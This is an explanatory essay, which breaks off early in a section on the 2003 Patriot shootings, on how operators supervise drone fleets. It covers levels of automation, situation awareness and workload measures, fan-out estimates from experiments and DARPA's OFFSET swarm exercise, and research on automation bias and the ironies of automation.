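# Supervising drones and commanding them in plain language: workload, trust and error

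## What does an operator do when the drones fly themselves?

A drone, or uncrewed system, is a vehicle that travels through the air, on land or at sea with no person aboard. People use drones to inspect buildings, survey crops, look for missing persons and fight wars. In the simplest arrangement, one person flies one aircraft by remote control. But many drones now have autopilots that can take off, hold their height in a gust, follow a list of points on a map and return when the battery runs low, so one person can take charge of several at once. That person, the operator, remains responsible for the mission but does little of the flying. The operator gives the vehicles orders, follows what they do and changes the orders when necessary. Armed forces call this work command and control.

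Suppose a search-and-rescue operator has five small drones to look for a hiker missing in a wooded valley. With one drone, she would steer along the stream herself, tilting the camera as she went. She cannot do that with five at once, so she marks the search area on a map and software divides it into strips. Each drone flies its own strip and sends her a picture whenever its thermal camera detects something warm. She may not touch the controls for minutes at a time. Then, within half a minute, drone 3 sends a picture of a warm shape under the trees, drone 5 runs low on battery and drone 2 loses its satellite position, and she has to decide which to deal with first.

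### The supervisor's cycle

Engineers call this kind of work supervisory control, and they studied it in undersea vehicles, power stations and aircraft long before anyone flew five small drones at once. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, gave a strict definition and a looser one. In the strict sense, a person sets the starting conditions for a computer, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer runs its own control loop, measuring what is happening, comparing that with the goal and correcting the difference. An autopilot does this when it tilts a drone back into position after a gust without involving the operator. In the looser sense, the computer expands a short command into detailed actions, or condenses raw data into a display, without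 correcting anything. The operator may be unable to tell which of these is happening, since she sees and acts only through the computer. The difference still matters to her, because only a drone that corrects for what it senses can steer round an unexpected crane.

The name comes from an analogy with managing people. A supervisor gives general directions, and staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize the results. The more capable the staff, the less the supervisor has to be involved. The analogy has a limit that matters for drones, because a human subordinate will usually query an order that seems odd, whereas software will do so only if its designers have provided for that.

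Sheridan and Hennessy's report divides the supervisor's behaviour into a cycle of five steps. She plans what the automation should do, choosing the strips, the height and the order of search. She instructs the computer by entering that plan. She monitors the drones as they carry it out and makes small adjustments, such as raising one over taller trees. She intervenes when the automation goes wrong or reaches its limits, breaking off one task to start another or flying a drone by hand. Finally, she learns from the search, and might plan narrower strips over dense forest next time. These steps run at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting feed back on each other almost at once, an intervention leads to new instructions after a longer delay, and what she has learned may not affect her planning until the next search.

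*Automation*, a later short essay by Sheridan, lists six functions, with diagnosis added between monitoring and intervening. Diagnosis is a useful addition because the right response depends on the cause of the problem. If drone 2 stops in mid-air, the operator has to find out whether it has lost its satellite signal or come too close to another drone before she intervenes.

One supervisor can run this cycle over many machines because the control has two layers. Sheridan and Hennessy describe an upper computer that exchanges commands and information with the person, and below it a set of simpler controllers that each handle one task. In a drone fleet, the lower controllers are the autopilots, and the upper layer is software that many developers now call an orchestrator, which turns the operator's intent into tasks for each vehicle and reports back. Fan-out is the number of robots that one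 person can direct this way with acceptable performance. Sheridan and Hennessy noted in 1984 that the supervisor cannot be aware of every event at once, and that the separation between layers, which normally spares her the detail, makes it very hard to assess the system's state when something goes wrong.

A recent experiment shows how the balance of the five steps changes as a fleet grows. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six experienced drone pilots supervised simulated fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones inspecting buildings in a city centre. The pilots wore a headset that displayed the whole scene as a miniature model, and each session lasted seven minutes. They stepped in more often with five drones, and one described changing routes by hand so that the smaller buildings would be finished first. With a large fleet, the same pilot said, "my priority is to keep everyone safe",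 and improving the plan had to wait. Another repeatedly went through a mental checklist of spacing, finished surfaces, warning sounds and batteries. One pilot instead coped with 15 drones by placing extra route points before takeoff, which moved the effort from reacting back into planning.

### How much to leave to the machine

Designers have to settle how much of each step the software takes over. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, introduced a ten-level scale for this. In the form that later writers usually reprint, it runs roughly as follows:

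1. The person does everything without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only on request.
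9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it.
10. The computer chooses and acts without any reference to the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the operator doesn't respond. At level 5 a drone waits for her approval, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless she vetoes the action. Suppose drone 3 proposes to drop below the treetops for a closer look at the warm shape, which may be the hiker, while the operator spends forty seconds on drone 2. Under the approval rule, drone 3 hovers and uses up battery, and the hiker may be left waiting. Under the veto rule, it descends, perhaps into branches, without anyone having checked. With five drones making proposals, approvals start to queue, which is the practical argument for a veto. But a veto protects only as far as the operator has the time and information to use it. Military and legal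 writers often say that a person who must approve is "in the loop" and one who can only veto is "on the loop", though they do not all use the terms in the same way.

A single scale from one to ten also doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and carrying out the choice. A designer can set each of them anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. The rescue operator might want drones that point their own cameras (gathering) and software that picks out warm shapes and ranks them by how likely they are to be a person (analysis). She might still choose which shape deserves a closer look, then let the autopilot fly there. The model was meant to help designers decide which functions to automate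 and how far, and it was based on the premise that automation changes human work as well as replacing some of it. When software finds the warm shapes, the operator no longer has to search for them, but she now has to sort hikers from deer.

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objected to a deeper assumption in the ten levels, that more automation must mean less human control. He treats the two as separate dimensions and wants designs that are high on both. A drone that flies entirely by itself, displays its intended route and stops at a single command would be an example. He is right that the scale combines two separate things. But a stop command is useful only if the operator notices a reason to give it, and an operator with five drones in the air runs short of attention.

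### Awareness and workload

Here she needs what researchers call situation awareness. Most of them use a three-level definition by the American engineer Mica Endsley: perceiving the relevant facts, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what comes next. For example, the operator perceives that drone 4 is at the far end of the valley with 30 per cent of its battery left, comprehends that this is barely enough to get home against the wind, and projects that within two minutes the drone will turn back and leave the northern strip unsearched. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), an article for people who test military equipment, stresses that awareness means having the information the task requires, which is far less than all the information available. It also advises testers not to infer awareness from results, because good awareness makes a good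 decision more likely but does not guarantee it, and an operator who has lost track of things can still be lucky.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026), a review of fourteen earlier reviews, reports that some researchers regard situation awareness as a mere label for many different mental processes, and that others locate it in the whole system of people, tools and displays instead of in one person's head. The second view has some force for drone operators, who keep much of the information they need on a status board and look at it when necessary.

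Workload is the mental demand of a task relative to the operator's capacity, and it is separate from how well she knows what her drones are doing. During a quiet ten minutes, she may have almost nothing to do and only a vague idea of where they are.

The best-supported test of awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), in which an experimenter freezes a simulation without warning, hides the displays and asks questions that have checkable answers. Xu and colleagues did this three times per session. They asked how many drones had stopped working automatically (perception), what had stopped each one (comprehension) and how many more would probably stop within the next minute (projection). The average score on these questions, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen.

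Those figures need some care because there were only six pilots, and their scores with fifteen drones varied widely. The simulated satellite failures also grew more likely with fleet size, so the pilots faced more faults as well as more drones. On similar questions about the progress of the mission, the average fell only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.70, and the perception score rose. That rise may be an artefact, because the pilots were asked which of five buildings had drones at work, and with fifteen drones in the air "all of them" becomes a good guess.

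Moens and colleagues recommend SAGAT as current best practice. They cite a meta-analysis in which it detected an expected difference in awareness in 85.5 per cent of 152 studies, and in 94 per cent of the 64 that had applied it as intended. Endsley produced both the technique and the meta-analysis, so independent confirmation would be useful. SAGAT's main weakness is that it requires freezing the task, which is impossible in a real search. *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars* raises the same problem for real road traffic. Researchers can instead question operators while they work, with the displays in view, but the best-known method of doing so detected expected differences in only 64 per cent of cases. Asking operators to rate their own awareness is easier still, but it provides poor evidence because people cannot report what they failed to notice. Their ratings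 tend to reflect confidence and workload instead.

The standard measure of workload is a questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, their own effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. The questionnaire is inexpensive and doesn't interrupt the task. But people answer from memory, and a single score for a whole session can hide a difficult half-minute when three drones needed help at once. Xu and colleagues used a similar ten-point scale based on the pilot's spare mental capacity, and the average workload rating rose from 4.2 with five drones to 5.8 and then 6.3.

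A secondary task measures spare capacity more directly. The experimenter gives the operator a minor extra job, such as pressing a key at every tone, and treats slow or missed responses as a sign that the main job has used up her attention. But the extra job itself adds to her workload. Questions asked mid-task have a similar effect. Moens and colleagues report that such questions worsened performance or workload in six of fifteen studies.

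Physiological signals such as heart rate, pupil size and brain activity can be measured continuously without interrupting the operator, but they respond to more than workload. Pupils react to light and emotion as well as to effort. Researchers have linked heart rate to both workload and situation awareness, so a faster pulse could mean that the operator understands the situation well or that she is struggling to keep up. Heart rate also takes time to settle, so short tasks give poor readings.

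### Orders in ordinary sentences

Every instruction takes attention away from monitoring. To send two drones back over the stream with a mouse, the operator has to look away from the camera pictures, select the drones, find the right menu and place the points. If she could say the instruction aloud, she could keep her eyes on the pictures and her hands free. Typing it would lose most of that advantage. She would also need less training, since she already speaks the language. This matters for a volunteer who joins the rescue team once a month and may never master a complicated control panel. These are reasons to expect a benefit, but they don't yet demonstrate one. They have become more persuasive with language models, because the operator no longer has to memorise a fixed list of phrases. Language models are AI systems trained on text that can interpret and produce sentences, plans or code.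 The Pentagon has held a prize competition, the Orchestrator challenge, for software that would let commanders direct drones this way.

A plain-language command can be much more ambiguous than a joystick movement. "Two of you check the stream again, lower this time" does not specify which two drones, which stretch of the stream, or how low, and there may be a second stream. The operator therefore has to check whether the drones interpreted her command correctly. She also has to know what they are doing now. This is the old problem of situation awareness, but she has fewer reminders because she no longer places each point on the map herself.

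An operator's trust in the system affects how closely she checks it. Sheridan and Hennessy observed that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems to them, whether or not it deserves that trust. If she trusts it too little, she will check every drone and lose the time she saved by speaking her orders. She can know when to check only if her trust is calibrated, meaning that it matches how reliable the system is at the task in hand. Drones carry out a misunderstood order as smoothly as a correct one. If two of them are flying low along the wrong stream, her map shows them following a stream, and she has to notice that it is the wrong one.

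## How many drones can one person supervise?

Whether the rescue operator could take on a sixth drone, or a twentieth, depends first on what roboticists call neglect time, which is how long a drone can go unattended before its work falls below an acceptable standard. Interaction time is how long she then needs to set it right, including finding it on the map and working out what it has been doing. These two times give a simple estimate of fan-out, the number of drones one person can supervise. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, credit the measure to Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who proposed it in 2003, and take the formula from a 2005 paper by Jacob Crandall and colleagues.

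### The arithmetic of fan-out

Suppose the operator spends 15 seconds on drone 1, which then searches well by itself for 90 seconds. In those 90 seconds she can give 15 seconds each to six other drones. By the time she has finished with the last of them, drone 1 needs her again. She can therefore handle those six and the first one:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 90/15 + 1 = 7

Drone 1 has the operator's attention for 15 seconds and then runs without her for 90, so its cycle lasts 105 seconds. Seven visits of 15 seconds also take 105 seconds. An operator supervising as many drones as the formula allows is therefore busy every second, with no time to answer the radio or look at the map as a whole.

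Several drones can also need help at once, so some have to wait. Suppose each one typically waits 15 seconds for the operator's attention. One way to allow for this is to add the waiting time to the interaction time, which lowers the estimate from seven drones to four: 90/(15 + 15) + 1 = 4.

That calculation makes most sense when the delay uses up her time as well as the drone's, for example because she needs 15 seconds to remember what drone 3 was doing. If drone 3 is hovering while she deals with drone 5, the wait takes none of her time. She could then run eight drones on a 120-second cycle, with each one hovering idle for an eighth of the time. The choice between four and eight depends on how much hovering is acceptable for the mission. In practice, the wait will grow beyond 15 seconds as more drones need her attention.

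The formula treats the drones as identical and independent, and it uses averages, which don't show the busiest moments. It also takes the acceptable standard as given. If the rescue team decides that every warm shape should be examined within 20 seconds, the neglect time may drop from 90 seconds to 20, which lowers the fan-out to about two for the same operator and drones.

How the drones depend on one another matters too. Taranta and colleagues describe three ways an operator's effort can grow with the number of robots. If the robots work independently, effort grows in proportion to their number. If two robots have to push a box by its corners, effort grows faster, because the operator keeps switching between them to hold the box straight. If one order sets a whole group going, effort hardly grows at all. For example, if a single 15-second order sends out ten drones, the interaction time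 per drone drops to 1.5 seconds, and the formula gives 90/1.5 + 1 = 61 drones. Claims that one person can run a hundred drones assume that one order can direct many of them.

### Ten drones on paper

Xu and colleagues used fan-out to choose the fleet sizes for their building-inspection experiment, in which five of the six pilots held a licence. In trial sessions, launching a recharged drone took about 5 seconds of a pilot's attention, rescuing one by hand about 38 seconds and replanning a route about 51. They expected each drone to need a launch every 526 seconds, and an average of 0.4 rescues and 0.4 new routes in a seven-minute session. Each drone would then need the pilot every 263 seconds on average, for just under 25 seconds at a time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a fan-out of 10.6, with no need to add one because the 263 seconds already include the interaction. Each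 drone therefore takes up a little over 9 per cent of the pilot's time.

The authors call 10.6 an upper bound. Outside a simulator, delays, poor video and position errors would make each interaction longer and leave less time between interactions.

The pilots' results fit a limit of about ten drones, though less neatly than they first appear to. The average drone covered 39.6 inspection points in a fleet of five, 38.2 in a fleet of ten and 32.1 in a fleet of fifteen, so the whole fleet covered about 198, 382 and 482 of the 532 points on the buildings. The last five drones therefore added only about 20 points each. The pilots might have been unable to keep them usefully employed, or the drones may have had too few points left to cover, since the fleet of fifteen covered nine-tenths of them. The fall in the pilots' awareness of what their drones were doing is better evidence of a human limit.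 Most of that fall came between five and ten drones.

Most of the licensed pilots thought five drones was a realistic number for real flights. One said, "10 will be pushing it, 15 I only do in a simulator." Two others liked ten as a compromise between coverage and effort. Some of the amateurs preferred fifteen because it covered the most ground. The licensed pilots may have been more cautious because they were more likely to have had to answer for a crash.

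### A hundred vehicles and one commander

Much larger numbers come from the Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET) of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It ended in November 2021 with an exercise in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Two teams sent out small, fairly cheap ground and air vehicles to find and secure targets. Printed codes stood in for people, bombs and clues. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe the results of the team led by Raytheon BBN and conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm.

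The "swarm commander" wore a virtual-reality headset, looked down on a model of the town and chose prepared plays, such as surveying the outside of a building. Software then picked nearby vehicles with suitable cameras, and each vehicle planned its own route. The commander could also start a prewritten mission plan that set off many plays at once.

The researchers measured two commanders over twelve shifts totaling about 22 hours. Both had helped develop the system, had been on the project since 2017 and used the interface for several hours a week. A newly trained soldier or firefighter might therefore do much worse.

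The figure of a hundred also includes simulated vehicles, which the commanders saw and directed just as they did real ones. On 16 November, when important visitors came to watch, one commander sent out 74 of the 91 real vehicles in the first 35 minutes. The team then added 30 simulated ones, and the commander deployed 103 different vehicles. They were not all moving at once, because the aircraft batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes and the mock enemy disabled many vehicles soon after launch. On the last day the team put 140 real vehicles in the launch area, but two commanders shared them.

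To estimate workload, the team recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing and posture with a chest strap, and speech and sound with a microphone and a noise meter. Neural networks turned these signals into separate scores for mental, physical, listening and speaking load. Every five seconds, the software combined these scores with one for visual load into an overall score out of 100, and counted 60 or more as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3 per cent) reached that threshold. They came from eight of the twelve shifts.

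The measurements behind the three per cent figure were weak. The commanders could not wear an eye tracker under the headset, so the visual score was a fixed average from a model of a different job, supervising one simulated aircraft. A fixed average cannot show peaks in visual workload, and watching a crowded display is a large part of a swarm commander's work. The noise meter kept failing, and the team filled the gaps with random values around the average. Because the scores were combined, a commander under extreme mental load might stay below 60 while standing still and saying nothing. Stress pushed the estimates up instead, by raising the physical score of people who were barely exerting themselves.

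The timing of the peaks is more informative than the total. On the visitors' day, 70 of the shift's 127 overload readings came in the first 35 minutes. The commander was trying to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, and wrote new orders for blocked vehicles instead of giving them time to free themselves. Another peak came while the commander was working out which returning vehicles had finished their tasks and which the enemy had disabled.

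The longest overload of the exercise came the next day and lasted four and a quarter minutes. The mobile network had been failing for most of an hour, the team was restarting the system with only 30 simulated vehicles, and the commander's orders were not going through. Later in the same shift, in high winds, one model of drone began falling from the sky. For several minutes the commander's display had no position reports, and colleagues were pressing for a recall, but the commander could not yet order one.

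Fleet size explains little of the difference in workload between shifts. The shift with the highest average workload involved 26 simulated vehicles. Earlier the same afternoon, the same commander had supervised about 80 with hardly any overload. The missions differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that the number of vehicles is a poor predictor of when a commander will be overloaded.

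That commander later described feeling "red lined" when the software could no longer be trusted to choose vehicles. It would assign real aircraft to orders meant for simulated ones, so the commander had to select the simulated aircraft individually, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew standing near the real ones. In terms of the formula, the commander could no longer give one order to a group and again had to spend interaction time on each vehicle.

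### The rest of the crew

Taranta and colleagues report that in the other OFFSET team, from Northrop Grumman, one operator with a laptop and a mouse controlled 174 real vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. The operator drew on a map instead of using a headset. One opening plan that deployed all the available vehicles needed nine plays and 14 drawn marks.

But the same team divided the human work into five roles, according to how much it had found that one person could handle without overload:

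- The swarm commander set the objectives and changed the plan as the mission went on, without directing the vehicles.
- The swarm operator turned the plan into orders and reported what the vehicles found.
- The swarm health engineer watched the network and the state of individual vehicles, and fixed faults remotely.
- The field operations officer organised launch, recovery, repairs and safety.
- Field support staff did the physical work of setting out, retrieving and maintaining the vehicles.

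At Fort Campbell the team had one person in each of the first four roles, eight or nine in field support, and a visiting network engineer. That makes 13 or 14 people for 174 vehicles, or about one for every 13. The authors expect field support to shrink as the hardware matures. The commander and the health engineer are harder to do without, because they decide what to do next and diagnose faults. Those are two of the supervisor's main jobs, and the rescue operator with five drones has to do both herself.

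The 174 vehicles also had a limited task, mainly the opening reconnaissance, because position and sensor errors kept the ground vehicles from entering buildings. Taranta and colleagues give no measurements of the operator's workload and say a proper user study should follow once the vehicles can do more.

The Raytheon team's lone commander had similar help from colleagues, who swapped batteries, watched for accidents and often decided which building to survey next. But both commanders said that talking to people outside the headset added to their workload.

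Vehicles in a large fleet can also block one another. Brown and Adams (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, explain why so many of the Raytheon team's vehicles did. DARPA had deliberately made the launch area small. Most of the vehicles were less than half a metre across, but their satellite positions could be wrong by up to five metres, so the team spaced them five metres apart on the ground. Surveying a single building took five aircraft, four for the walls and one for the roof, and the mission plan often launched many surveys at once. An aircraft with no clear route had to hover while it searched for another route, which drained its battery and made it return sooner, possibly into the path of the next wave.

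This undermines the assumption that neglect time is a fixed property of a drone. A drone that can fly unattended for 90 seconds in an empty sky may need attention after 30 in a crowded one. Brown and Adams cite earlier research in which each robot's output fell as the group grew. The group's overall performance improved at first, but beyond a certain size, adding robots made it worse.

### When the fleet grows or shrinks

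The number of drones rarely stays the same for a whole mission, because batteries run out and drones break down. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how such changes affect the person watching. They showed 34 people, recruited online, seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 drones flocking across a screen. In each clip one drone vanished, and participants had to name its colour and then rate their mental workload from 1 to 7. The order of the clips varied, so a swarm of 12, for example, sometimes followed a smaller swarm and sometimes a larger one.

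When the swarm had just grown by two or four drones, participants mostly rated the workload the same as, or lower than, when its size had not changed. When it had just shrunk by two, they rated the workload the same or higher, as if they still felt some of the earlier effort. After changes of eight or more, these differences faded, but accuracy fell when the swarm had grown and improved when it had shrunk. The researchers think a big change makes people start afresh.

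The rating method may explain the effect of small changes. People who have to give a rating every few seconds may stay close to their last number, which would raise their ratings after a larger swarm and lower them after a smaller one. The authors call the results of the first of their two studies modest. Spotting a missing dot is also very different from running a search, where software would usually report the lost drone and the operator would have to decide what to do about it. Still, a rescue team could easily bring in extra drones two at a time instead of eight, and a test with a constant fleet can't show any effect these changes have on the operator.

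### Can advice raise the number?

*Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2025) describes software meant to help the operator by suggesting what to do next. In a task close to the rescue example, one person supervises six simulated drones over a town for 20 minutes and looks for 18 to 20 targets. When the image-recognition software is confident enough that it has found someone, the drone stops and waits for the operator to confirm or reject the sighting. Faulty drones also send alerts. The operator can change the drones' height and speed, and how confident the image-recognition software must be before it interrupts her.

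To advise the operator, the software uses a model that predicts how well a search will go after a given action. Recordings of people at work are expensive to collect, so the researchers recorded a small number of operators and generated about 1,000 artificial searches by slightly changing what those people had done. They trained the model on the results. During a real session, the software scores the available actions and lists up to three of the best, which the operator is free to ignore.

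Forty people took part in the project. Some only provided recordings without the adviser, and the rest searched both with and without it. Barr and colleagues report that the advice significantly improved performance. The fan-out formula suggests two ways it could have helped. A ranked list shortens both the time the operator spends deciding which drone to help and the time the drone most in need of help has to wait. In the earlier recordings, operators who had left faulty drones waiting typically found fewer targets. The software could also recommend raising the confidence threshold, which people rarely did on their own. With a higher threshold, drones interrupt the operator less often and so have a longer neglect time, but they risk flying past somebody.

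But the participants had six drones both with and without the adviser. Advice helped them use the six more effectively, but the experiment did not test whether they could have managed eight. Advice also takes time to read. In a preliminary version, the advice was on a separate tab from the drones' alerts, and operators felt pressed to deal with the alerts and often missed the advice.

### Why the answers run from two to 174

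Barr and colleagues cite an experiment in which people worked well with two drones that needed a lot of control, but even experienced operators struggled with three. Taranta and colleagues cite earlier work that put the limit at eight to twelve robots, and a project in which two people controlled 50 aircraft. Their own operator supervised 174. These figures can all be right because the operators were doing different jobs. Hunt and colleagues consider it impractical to define a universal swarm size, because the limit depends on the demands of the task, the means of control and the swarm's behaviour. In the OFFSET results, it also depended on the reliability of the radio link and the number of colleagues nearby.

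Regulators still have to set a limit. The US rules for small civil drones, known as Part 107, began in 2016 with a limit of one aircraft per pilot, which the Federal Aviation Administration could waive. Light shows are an exception, with hundreds of drones under one operator. The organisers set each drone's path before takeoff and keep spectators out of the area below. Delivery and search drones fly over places that nobody has prepared, so the number that one person can safely supervise depends much more on how often the drones need help and how quickly they must get it.

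For the same reason, a rescue team can't rely on the number of drones per operator from a light show or from Fort Campbell. It would have to run its own searches, without removing the faults, and count how many drones its operator can still handle when one has lost its position, another is low on battery and the map is half a minute out of date.

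## Why do operators miss the failures of reliable machines?

A drone that loses its position every ten minutes keeps its operator alert. If engineers improve it until it fails once a month, more searches will succeed and the operator will have less to do. But she may be slower to notice the monthly failure and worse at dealing with it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using examples from industrial plants and aircraft flight decks.

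### The work that automation leaves

Bainbridge's argument starts with designers who regard people as unreliable and automate as much as they can. They can automate only what they know how to specify, so the operator keeps the rest, which tends to include the hardest part. The operator has to monitor the machinery and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that fade without use. Experienced plant operators can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while novices overshoot and have to correct. After months of watching a screen, an expert may perform like a novice. Yet people usually have to take over because something unusual has happened, so they need more skill than average and fewer distractions. The rescue operator might have to fly drone 3 out of a gully by hand, in gusting wind, even though she last touched the controls in spring.

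The operator also needs to know what has just been happening. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour early to get a feel for the process before taking charge. An operator whose drone suddenly needs help doesn't get this preparation.

Even an operator who is watching can miss a failure. Designers often install automation because it can decide faster than a person and use more information. The operator then can't check in real time that it is following its rules, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If one of a drone's motors weakens, the autopilot may keep the drone level by driving that motor harder, until the motor reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

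She also mentioned a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. A drone operator who has always flown with an autopilot is in one of those later generations.

### Four ways to miss one fault

Suppose drone 4's software stops detecting warm shapes forty minutes into the search. The drone keeps flying its strip and sending video, and no alarm sounds.

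The operator may be watching the video and still miss the hiker, because her vigilance has declined. Bainbridge cited research from 1950 as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Researchers disagree about the cause. According to *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber et al., 2019), Peter Hancock blames typical laboratory displays, which bore people and take away their sense of control. Real workplaces may not resemble these displays. Joel Warm and colleagues think vigilance is likely to suffer wherever automation turns an active controller into a monitor, however good the display. They also found a decline in a drone-control study.

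An operator may hardly look at drone 4 because it has worked perfectly all season and drone 2 has not. Checking a machine less than she should because it has been reliable is called complacency. But checking a reliable machine less is partly a sensible use of limited attention, so it is hard to say how much checking would have been enough.

She may also see a warm shape in the video and pass over it because the software has not marked it. This kind of automation bias is called an error of omission, in which she fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. In an error of commission, she acts on wrong advice. For example, if working software had labelled the hiker a deer, she might have accepted the label even though the hiker was wearing a rucksack. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than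 with automation whose accuracy varied (quoted in Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, *What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026).

Finally, she may discover the fault but not know how to respond. If she has not been following drone 4, she can't tell when its detection software stopped or which part of the strip needs another search. Researchers would say she is "out of the loop" and has lost situation awareness.

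Fatigue and excessive trust often occur together, but they need different remedies. Rest may help a tired operator, but not one who has decided that a drone needs no watching. If a record shows only that the operator failed to act, it isn't enough to tell which problem was responsible.

### One failure in seventeen hours

If the software makes one decision a minute and gets one in a thousand wrong, an error occurs about once every 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. An operator on a four-hour shift has about a 21 per cent chance of encountering an error. After 17 hours, more than a third of operators would still have seen none.

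An operator who checks every decision will also object to some that are correct. Suppose she checks 1,000 decisions, one of which is wrong, and misjudges one in a hundred. She will probably catch the error, but she will also object to about ten correct decisions. When she disagrees with the software, it will be right about ten times out of eleven, so she will soon learn to defer to it, usually correctly.

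A larger fleet makes errors more frequent but no easier to find. If one decision in a thousand were wrong, fifty drones that each make one decision a minute would produce an error about every 20 minutes, and the operator would have just over a second to check each decision.

Rarity also makes the problem hard to study. At this rate, a researcher would have to watch one operator for 333 hours to see them face twenty errors. An experiment of an hour or two needs a machine that fails far more often, which may make participants more suspicious of it than they would be of a real product.

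### What experiments have measured

The broadest test of Bainbridge's argument is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues, who combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. For each experiment, they calculated the rank correlation (from −1 to +1) between the degree of automation and each outcome, and averaged the results. More automation went with better performance while the machine worked (+0.51) and worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). Situation awareness tended to fall as automation increased (−0.29). Workload ratings also fell slightly on average, but the results varied widely between experiments.

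Six of the experiments compared automation that helped people understand a situation with automation that also helped choose or carry out the action. In those six, the trade-off was much steeper, at +0.68 and −0.90. This suggests that software that ranks warm shapes is less risky for the rescue operator than software that decides which one to visit. But only nine of the 18 experiments measured how people coped after a breakdown, so the −0.90 comes from a handful of experiments at most, and the participants in most of the experiments were students.

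Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. Research on cars has also produced conflicting results. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier studies in which partial automation led to a poor level of mental workload, and others in which workload was similar to manual driving.

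In *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues (2013) had participants supervise a simulated group of vehicles for four hours, with input needed only every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for almost half the time. According to MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag*, they supervised four drones, and they checked their phones, read books and got up for snacks. They had to work on the task for only 5 per cent of the time, but most kept themselves busy for 11 per cent.

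Many of them still did well. The second-best participant was distracted for almost a third of the session but scored only 1 per cent below the best, because he kept returning to the screen. The evidence is weak for MIT News's suggestion that some distraction might improve performance. The top scorer paid the most attention, and *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a master's thesis from the same laboratory, reports that more focused attention predicted better performance and that this attention declined over the four hours. An occasional look at the screen works if the machine alerts the operator or the problem can wait, but it would be much less use against a silent fault like drone 4's.

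Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries respond to advice. Participants saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then gave them advice, which was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer. With AI advice, the estimated rate of switching was 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI, peaked at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most.

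Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But they counted every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so their curve measures how readily people took advice, not how often it misled them. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, hardly better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to listen to advice.

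Kahn and colleagues measured responses to correct and wrong advice separately. In 2025 they gave the task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where people could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the comparison group in 9 per cent. Counting only trials with wrong advice, the rates estimated from the researchers' statistical model are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often (44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials), though some people who rejected it may simply have been confident in their own answers.

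The cadets' training may explain their better results, but they were also more accurate during practice (77 per cent against 52) and took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but that doesn't prove West Point's teaching caused it. Neither experiment tested errors of omission, and participants in both received wrong advice far too often for the results to show how people cope with one error in 17 hours.

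### The Patriot shootings

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three aircrew. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only with the operator's approval, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless the operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had studied the system since the late 1970s, writes that the automatic mode's logic came from Safeguard, an earlier defence against nuclear missiles, but Patriot had to work in much more crowded skies.

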